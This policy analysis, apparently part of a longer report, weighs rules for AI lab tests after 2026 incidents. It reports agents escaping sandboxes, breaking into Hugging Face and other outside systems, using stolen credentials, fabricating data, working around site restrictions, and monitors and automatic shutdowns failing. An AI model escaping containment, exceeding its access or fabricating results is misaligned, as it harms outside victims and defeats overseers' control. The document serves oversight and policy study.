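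Containment rules cause less delay but could make tests less realistic, which is why Irregular's Dan Lahav thinks some models may need controlled internet access. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says in a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal that companies are already testing models on the internet, "intentionally or not". A rule could allow a connection if someone monitors it closely. But bystanders would then depend on the monitors, and some of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident when the company tested them on it.

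On reporting, Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school says the worst outcome would be companies concealing vulnerabilities because a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where companies need both incentives to disclose defects and credible consequences if they don't.

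The 2026 record partly supports Laseter, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs and publish what it found. But OpenAI said nothing about its agents hijacking RubyGems and a German wiki until outside researchers discovered it. Parker's comparison also has a weakness, because customers often notice a faulty product and an internal test has no customers.

Arnold and Llerena add that a badly written rule can discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law says how thorough these must be, it has an incentive to do them badly or not at all. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Reporting this way would reduce companies' fear of punishment, but an anonymous report doesn't help a victim find out whose agent broke in.

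### Use, development and research

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed rules on AI development well before the incidents. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, its head of AI policy, Perault (2025), observes that no single law governs how companies build computers, but that people who commit crimes with computers are liable. Perault has also warned that state rules could cripple start-ups, according to Pluribus News. The January 2026 a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* presents development rules as hard to define, easy to get around and likely to become obsolete.

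These are reasonable arguments against telling companies how to train a model, but they are much weaker against rules for tests that could reach outsiders. When a company's agent breaks into someone else's system, the company has arguably used a computer to harm another business, and Perault's principle would make it liable. But if an agent stays in its sandbox, it harms nobody outside the company, and a rule requiring permission for that test would restrict research itself.

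The difficulty of separating research from use also matters less for containment. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does, for example whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A containment rule based on such criteria could cover any agent with hacking tools and no filters, whether the company was training, testing or using it.

The company would still have to classify its own agents, and a regulator couldn't easily check the classification. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to verify, but it might cover OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents and miss the four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that did the most serious damage among Anthropic's cases.

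In a discussion with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, a16z also argued that states risk exceeding their constitutional authority when they set rules for building models, because Congress governs the national market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. California also has an obvious interest in what happens inside a San Francisco laboratory. But a laboratory can move its tests to another state much more easily than it can give up its Californian customers, so a state rule on testing may achieve less than one on products.

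### Trade secrets and security

A report on a failed test may reveal how a company trains its models or describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have good reasons to fear leaks, but note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential material.

AI companies have also shown that they can give outsiders access. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic as part of METR's work on unreleased models, pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch a rogue deployment. Such visits are limited evidence, however, because companies negotiate their terms. OpenAI, for example, could remove non-public information from METR's account of the breach. A government with compulsory access might hold sensitive files on every laboratory, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

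Keeping reports confidential would answer much of the objection, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" after the attack (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Hugging Face has asked for the agents' traces, and a confidential report to a state office wouldn't provide them.

### Rivalry with China

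According to Huamani and Chan, the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. President Donald Trump has called fear of AI a hoax, according to Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a middle position, saying Congress could guard against the most serious threats without "harming our ability to stay ahead".

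A long approval process could slow American laboratories while Chinese ones carried on, but Eco-Business's *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* says that China has already built an extensive framework for AI risks. That weakens the claim that Chinese laboratories are unregulated, but it doesn't show that China's rules cover internal hacking tests or that anyone enforces them.

Concern about China arguably favours regulating containment. Kwon and Casper warn that foreign states may try to steal internal models, and they recommend development environments cut off from the internet, which would also help keep agents from escaping. Requiring such environments would slow development, but it would protect against theft as well as escapes.

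Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The suspicion is most reasonable for licensing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a newcomer. It is less convincing for reporting rules that apply only to the largest developers.

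Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before release and that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense", according to notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A testing mandate wouldn't necessarily limit how OpenAI runs its tests, and it could require more of them.

### Existing law and voluntary change

Opponents of new rules can argue that existing law already works. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes existing laws that are shaping enforcement and liability for AI security incidents around the world. OpenAI also changed its safety practices without waiting for a new law, and by August it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

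But OpenAI made these changes only after the breach, although its agents had been getting onto the internet since May. Liability also works badly for victims who don't know that an agent broke in. Reporting rules would make liability more effective, so supporting liability is no reason to oppose reporting rules.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI says voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". This is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose technical report gave much more detail than California's form would have required. The stronger complaint is that companies choose which incidents to disclose. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that laboratories were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many may be trivial, and a regulator that received a separate report on each would struggle to find the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report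 on whether an event was unexpected, indicated a dangerous ability or exposed a security failure, even if nobody was harmed.

### Whether containment is enough

Klonick writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", and that Congress should "regulate the door". That describes Anthropic's cases well, since the internet connection was open. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents used a previously unknown flaw. Still, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI could answer that some tasks require software downloads, but it had already seen agents break into that service.

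MacCarthy and Beier agree that better sandboxes might have contained these agents, but they doubt that any sandbox available today would reliably contain a much more capable model. If they are right, containment rules would reduce escapes but not eliminate them, and the case for permission rules would depend on how bad the remaining escapes could be.

People who have studied the breach disagree about that. Ajeya Cotra, one of its independent investigators, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Klonick thinks such talk also advertises the companies' products and pushes legislators towards drastic remedies that are hard to undo. The harm so far has been modest, which supports Klonick's approach but is limited evidence about stronger models.

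A permission rule would be easiest to defend if it covered only tests in which a single escape could kill people or disable essential services. But companies often run a test to find out whether a model is that dangerous, so the authority would have to decide before anyone knew.

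## Ways to oversee tests inside a laboratory

Legislators could adapt rules from biology, medicine, aviation and nuclear power to AI tests, but an AI agent, unlike a virus, can study its containment and look for a way out.

### Containment that gets stricter with capability

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which depend on the microbe and what staff do with it. The last column of the table gives a similar scale for AI agents as an illustration. No regulator has adopted it.

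| Level | Typical microbe | Main precautions in biology | Possible rule for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary laboratory bench | Model with little hacking ability: ordinary sandbox |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, protective cabinets | Model that can exploit known flaws: no direct internet access, and a check of every connection before the test |
| 3 | Tuberculosis | Controlled airflow, sealed rooms | Model that can find unknown flaws: no shared service with a route outside, and live monitoring |
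| 4 | Ebola | Separate zone, full-body suits or sealed cabinets | Model that could disable essential services: machines with no physical link to other networks |

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reserves its strictest security for its Astra models and all cyber-related work. The company now designs its networks so that breaking into one job or one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. This addresses the main weakness in July, when the agents got out through a single shared service.

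A standards agency could define the levels, and a committee at each company could assign tests to them. American institutions that receive federal money for certain genetic research must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other connection to the institution. A committee for AI tests might include an outside security engineer and someone from a company that hosts other people's code. Stix and colleagues propose a board to supervise decisions about internal deployment and a separate team for technical monitoring, but both would be part of the company.

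OpenAI writes that its new isolation rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra jobs were still waiting to restart in mid-August. A simple check of the connection would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and it would have been much less burdensome than OpenAI's rules.

A company has to choose the level of precaution before the test shows how capable the model is. Biologists often handle an unidentified sample more carefully until they know what it contains, and a company could similarly assume that each new model is at least as capable as the last. The level should also depend on what the agent can reach, since even a small model like Claude Haiku 4.5 could send a false tip to the police.

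Even strict containment can fail where organizations share infrastructure. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought it had probably leaked from drains that a government institute shared with a vaccine company.

### Notice or approval before a dangerous test

Before testing a new drug on people, an American company must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can normally start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An independent review board must also approve the plan, and the FDA can stop the trial later if patients are in danger. One plan covers all the patients in a trial, so an AI authority could review one plan for a series of test runs.

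The plan could describe the model, the number of agents, the network connections, the safeguards removed and the person who can stop the test. For ExploitGym, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was removing the instruction to stay within bounds and why so many tasks had no permitted solution. A reviewer could have raised both points without knowing about the flaw in the package software.

But reviewers mostly see what the company believes about its own test. Anthropic and its partner Irregular would have written in good faith that the agents had no internet access, and an authority that relied on that statement would have approved the tests.

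Approval also takes time and requires officials who understand the experiments, so it makes most sense for the highest level of the scale. For other tests, a company could notify the authority and begin. The New York and Illinois offices that will register large developers could keep a confidential list of hacking tests. OpenAI did not discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in until four days after Hugging Face announced, on July 16, that an unknown intruder had broken in. With such a list, officials could have asked every company on it to check its agents when the announcement was made.

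### Reports of near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can punish pilots. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

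Something similar to the United warning happened in the AI industry in 2026. A team at OpenAI noticed agents on the internet in late May, but Anthropic didn't start searching its records until July 23. If an anonymous warning had gone to every laboratory in early June, Anthropic might have found its open connection about seven weeks sooner.

A useful threshold for reporting would be any contact with an outside system that the developer hadn't allowed, any use of a credential that nobody had given the agent, or any interference with monitoring. It wouldn't require injuries or large losses, as the state laws mostly do. A body with no power to punish could collect the reports, as NASA does. The protection for reporting should cover any employee, including one who finds the problem while doing other work. This protection could also reduce the company's fine, but it shouldn't affect a victim's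 claim for damages.

OpenAI set up a voluntary process of this kind in September. Any employee can flag a case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It published six cases along with the process. In one, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

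The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, and they want the problem fixed because their own lives are at risk. In a laboratory test, the agent may be the only witness, and METR found no agent that alerted a human during the July attack. Near-miss reporting therefore depends on monitoring, which is the expensive part of such a system.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, the computing used to run models, adds roughly 20% to its cost. A test programme that used $10 million of inference would need about $2 million more to monitor all of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing it now monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

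### Inspectors with access to the logs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two inspectors at each operating power plant. They can stay at one site for up to seven years, a limit meant to keep them from growing too close to the operator. Kwon and Casper note that the inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector at an AI company would need similar access to transcripts and network settings, and the right to question staff.

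Whether inspectors find a problem depends heavily on how they look for it. If six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search went wrong, an inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Software can read more transcripts, but it can also miss a break-in, as Anthropic's did. An inspector who tested the connection would have found the problem on the first day.

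At OpenAI, an inspector would have been most useful in early July, when the leaders in charge didn't understand what the agents' message board meant. An outsider with no stake in restarting the evaluation might have asked about it.

OpenAI is trying out a private form of oversight. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first "embedded" assessors. The protocols cover a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is more access than most outsiders have had. However, the assessors are there by agreement with the company, whereas a government inspector wouldn't need its consent to return or to examine activity from a different month.

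Fees on the largest developers could pay for this oversight, as the nuclear industry's fees cover most of its regulator's budget. Reading the logs would add to the cost, judging by METR's computing bill for a single incident.

### A power to halt, and the Kill Switch Act

Stopping an agent can be difficult even after an alarm goes off. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

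OpenAI introduced its central switch, Control Room, seven weeks later. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the company's policies, explains that the switch acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. For frontier research, the models' output also stops if Control Room breaks down.

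Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 to make such a capability compulsory (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The draft is dated July 13, so its main provisions predate OpenAI's disclosure of the breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

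Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but this request wouldn't suspend the order. Fines could reach $20 million a day for violations of the halt provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

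Covered incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend. Unlike California's law, the bill requires no injury or damage for this category. The definition would fit the Hugging Face attack well, but it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and ExploitGym was clearly a structured test, so OpenAI would probably win this argument. A training run is less obviously a test, so the bill might cover the September agent that asked a chatbot a question but not the July agents that broke into a company. Legislators could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as an agent affects a system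 outside the exercise.

Timing is another weakness. The department can't give an order until it decides that an incident has occurred, and it must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill's reporting deadline is as long as California's, so a report on the July attack would have been due more than three weeks after the break-in. In July, the duty to have a working switch would have mattered more than the government's power to use it, but the switch would have helped only if the company knew its agents were loose.

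Lieu argues that the government needs options between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown. His example is the June export control order against Anthropic, which he calls a "blunt trade instrument". This is a good argument for graduated powers over released models. Halting an internal test does much less harm than shutting down a released model, so legislators could reasonably set a lower threshold for ordering a halt.

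On August 6, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

### A duty to notify and help the victim

A rule for AI tests could require a company to tell outsiders as soon as it had good reason to think that its agent had entered their systems. Drivers have a similar duty when they hit a parked car, and must usually find the owner or leave a note, whoever was at fault. The company would report what the agent reached, which credentials it took and where it put any copied data. State attorneys general could enforce the rule, and most of the cost would be staff time.

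The rule would have been most useful to Australia, which did not learn of the Medicare breach for months. TechSpot reports that OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records. That might excuse a delay in telling the public, but the agency running the portal still needed a prompt private warning so it could check for itself.

Anthropic did better with its first three victims, beginning to notify them about three days after it identified the incidents. That timing would roughly meet a 72-hour deadline but miss a 24-hour one.

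OpenAI's voluntary timetable is weakest for these cases. Fried and Sabin report that complex incidents involving third parties go on the slower track, and legal or security obligations can delay the details further. A company may need to keep a software flaw secret until it is fixed, but it can notify the victim privately without revealing the flaw to everyone else.

The laboratory's help to a victim should include the agents' logs, with unrelated secrets removed. It could also include a model for analysing the attack, since the safety filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI already gives vetted security experts access to stronger hacking abilities through a programme called Daybreak, according to 日本時事新聞. It could therefore offer a victim the same access within hours.

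Such a duty wouldn't have shortened the July attack, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible.

### What the companies changed

After its August pause, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because of the escape to the chatbot. It will not resume training the model involved, and it planned a new run with more alignment work.

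OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

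*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, brings these changes together. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment, which is now offline for training. An agent that reaches the internet should trigger an alarm and an automatic stop. An internal safety group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

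The ban on internet access doesn't cover internal deployment, when a model can also reach internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. OpenAI monitors all internal use and relies more on the model's training and on filters.

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. The company also plans better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). The suspension covers evaluations, so it wouldn't prevent a similar mistake during everyday work.

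Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can read the policies and see when a company discloses an incident, but not when an employee first flagged it, so they can't tell whether OpenAI meets its own deadlines. They also can't check that a training cluster is offline or that a model stops within 35 seconds. The embedded assessors may be able to check some of these things, and what they publish will be better evidence than the company's own description.

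People outside a laboratory sometimes detect harmful behavior by its agents. Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot reported it in late September, and the department found no sign that the attempt had worked. Outside reports can show that containment failed, but a lack of reports doesn't show that it works.

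### The Hugging Face test under a combined regime

Suppose three rules had been in force since the start of 2026. The first would have required companies to follow the containment scale above. The second would have required them to report near misses within 72 hours, the deadline New York will use for serious incidents. The third would have let an authority halt a test or forbid a restart and, unlike the Kill Switch Act, would not have excluded testing.

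| Date | What the rules would require | How they could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 20 | OpenAI assigns the prototype to level 3, which rules out a shared service with a route outside | OpenAI chooses level 2, because nobody has seen the model find an unknown flaw |
| May 8 | Monitoring picks up an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet, and OpenAI reports it | Nobody notices; at that time OpenAI didn't monitor every run that used tools |
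| Late May | The team that notices forbidden internet access reports it, and other laboratories receive a warning | The team treats it as a software fault |
| June 27 | On-call staff pause the evaluation after the alert, and OpenAI reports the scanning | Staff decide that scanning is normal in a hacking test |
| July 5 | OpenAI reports that agents took over the package service, and the authority forbids a restart until the company explains the message board | The authority accepts the repairs as sufficient |
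| July 8 | Monitoring detects agents on the internet and stops the run | The alarm comes late, or the automatic stop fails as it did in September |
| After a halt | OpenAI removes everything the agents left behind | Other agents find what remains, as they did on July 19 |

OpenAI would have had until July 8 to file the July 5 report, but the evaluations resumed on July 7. A company could follow the reporting rule and still restart a test before the authority had heard anything. The rules would therefore need to keep a test stopped until the company has filed its report and the authority has had a few days to read it. July 5 was also the Sunday of a holiday weekend, so the authority would need staff on duty on weekends and holidays.

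Even if the test had restarted, there would still have been time to stop it. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8 and first got data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. An alarm as quick as the one in September, followed by the same slow manual shutdown, would have ended the run before 03:00 that day. A switch that works in 35 seconds would have protected Hugging Face no better, because the agents took days to get there.

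However, OpenAI is less optimistic about the alarm. It thinks its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which could mean as late as July 10, after the agents had taken over the Modal customer's application. Stopping the models also would not necessarily have stopped programs they had already started on other people's machines.

Most of the possible failures in the table are errors of judgement. On June 27 the detection tool worked, but people decided to let the evaluation continue. Since August, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This rule makes stopping the default, but how well it works depends on who decides whether an alert is false, and a research team waiting for the run's results is poorly placed to make that decision.
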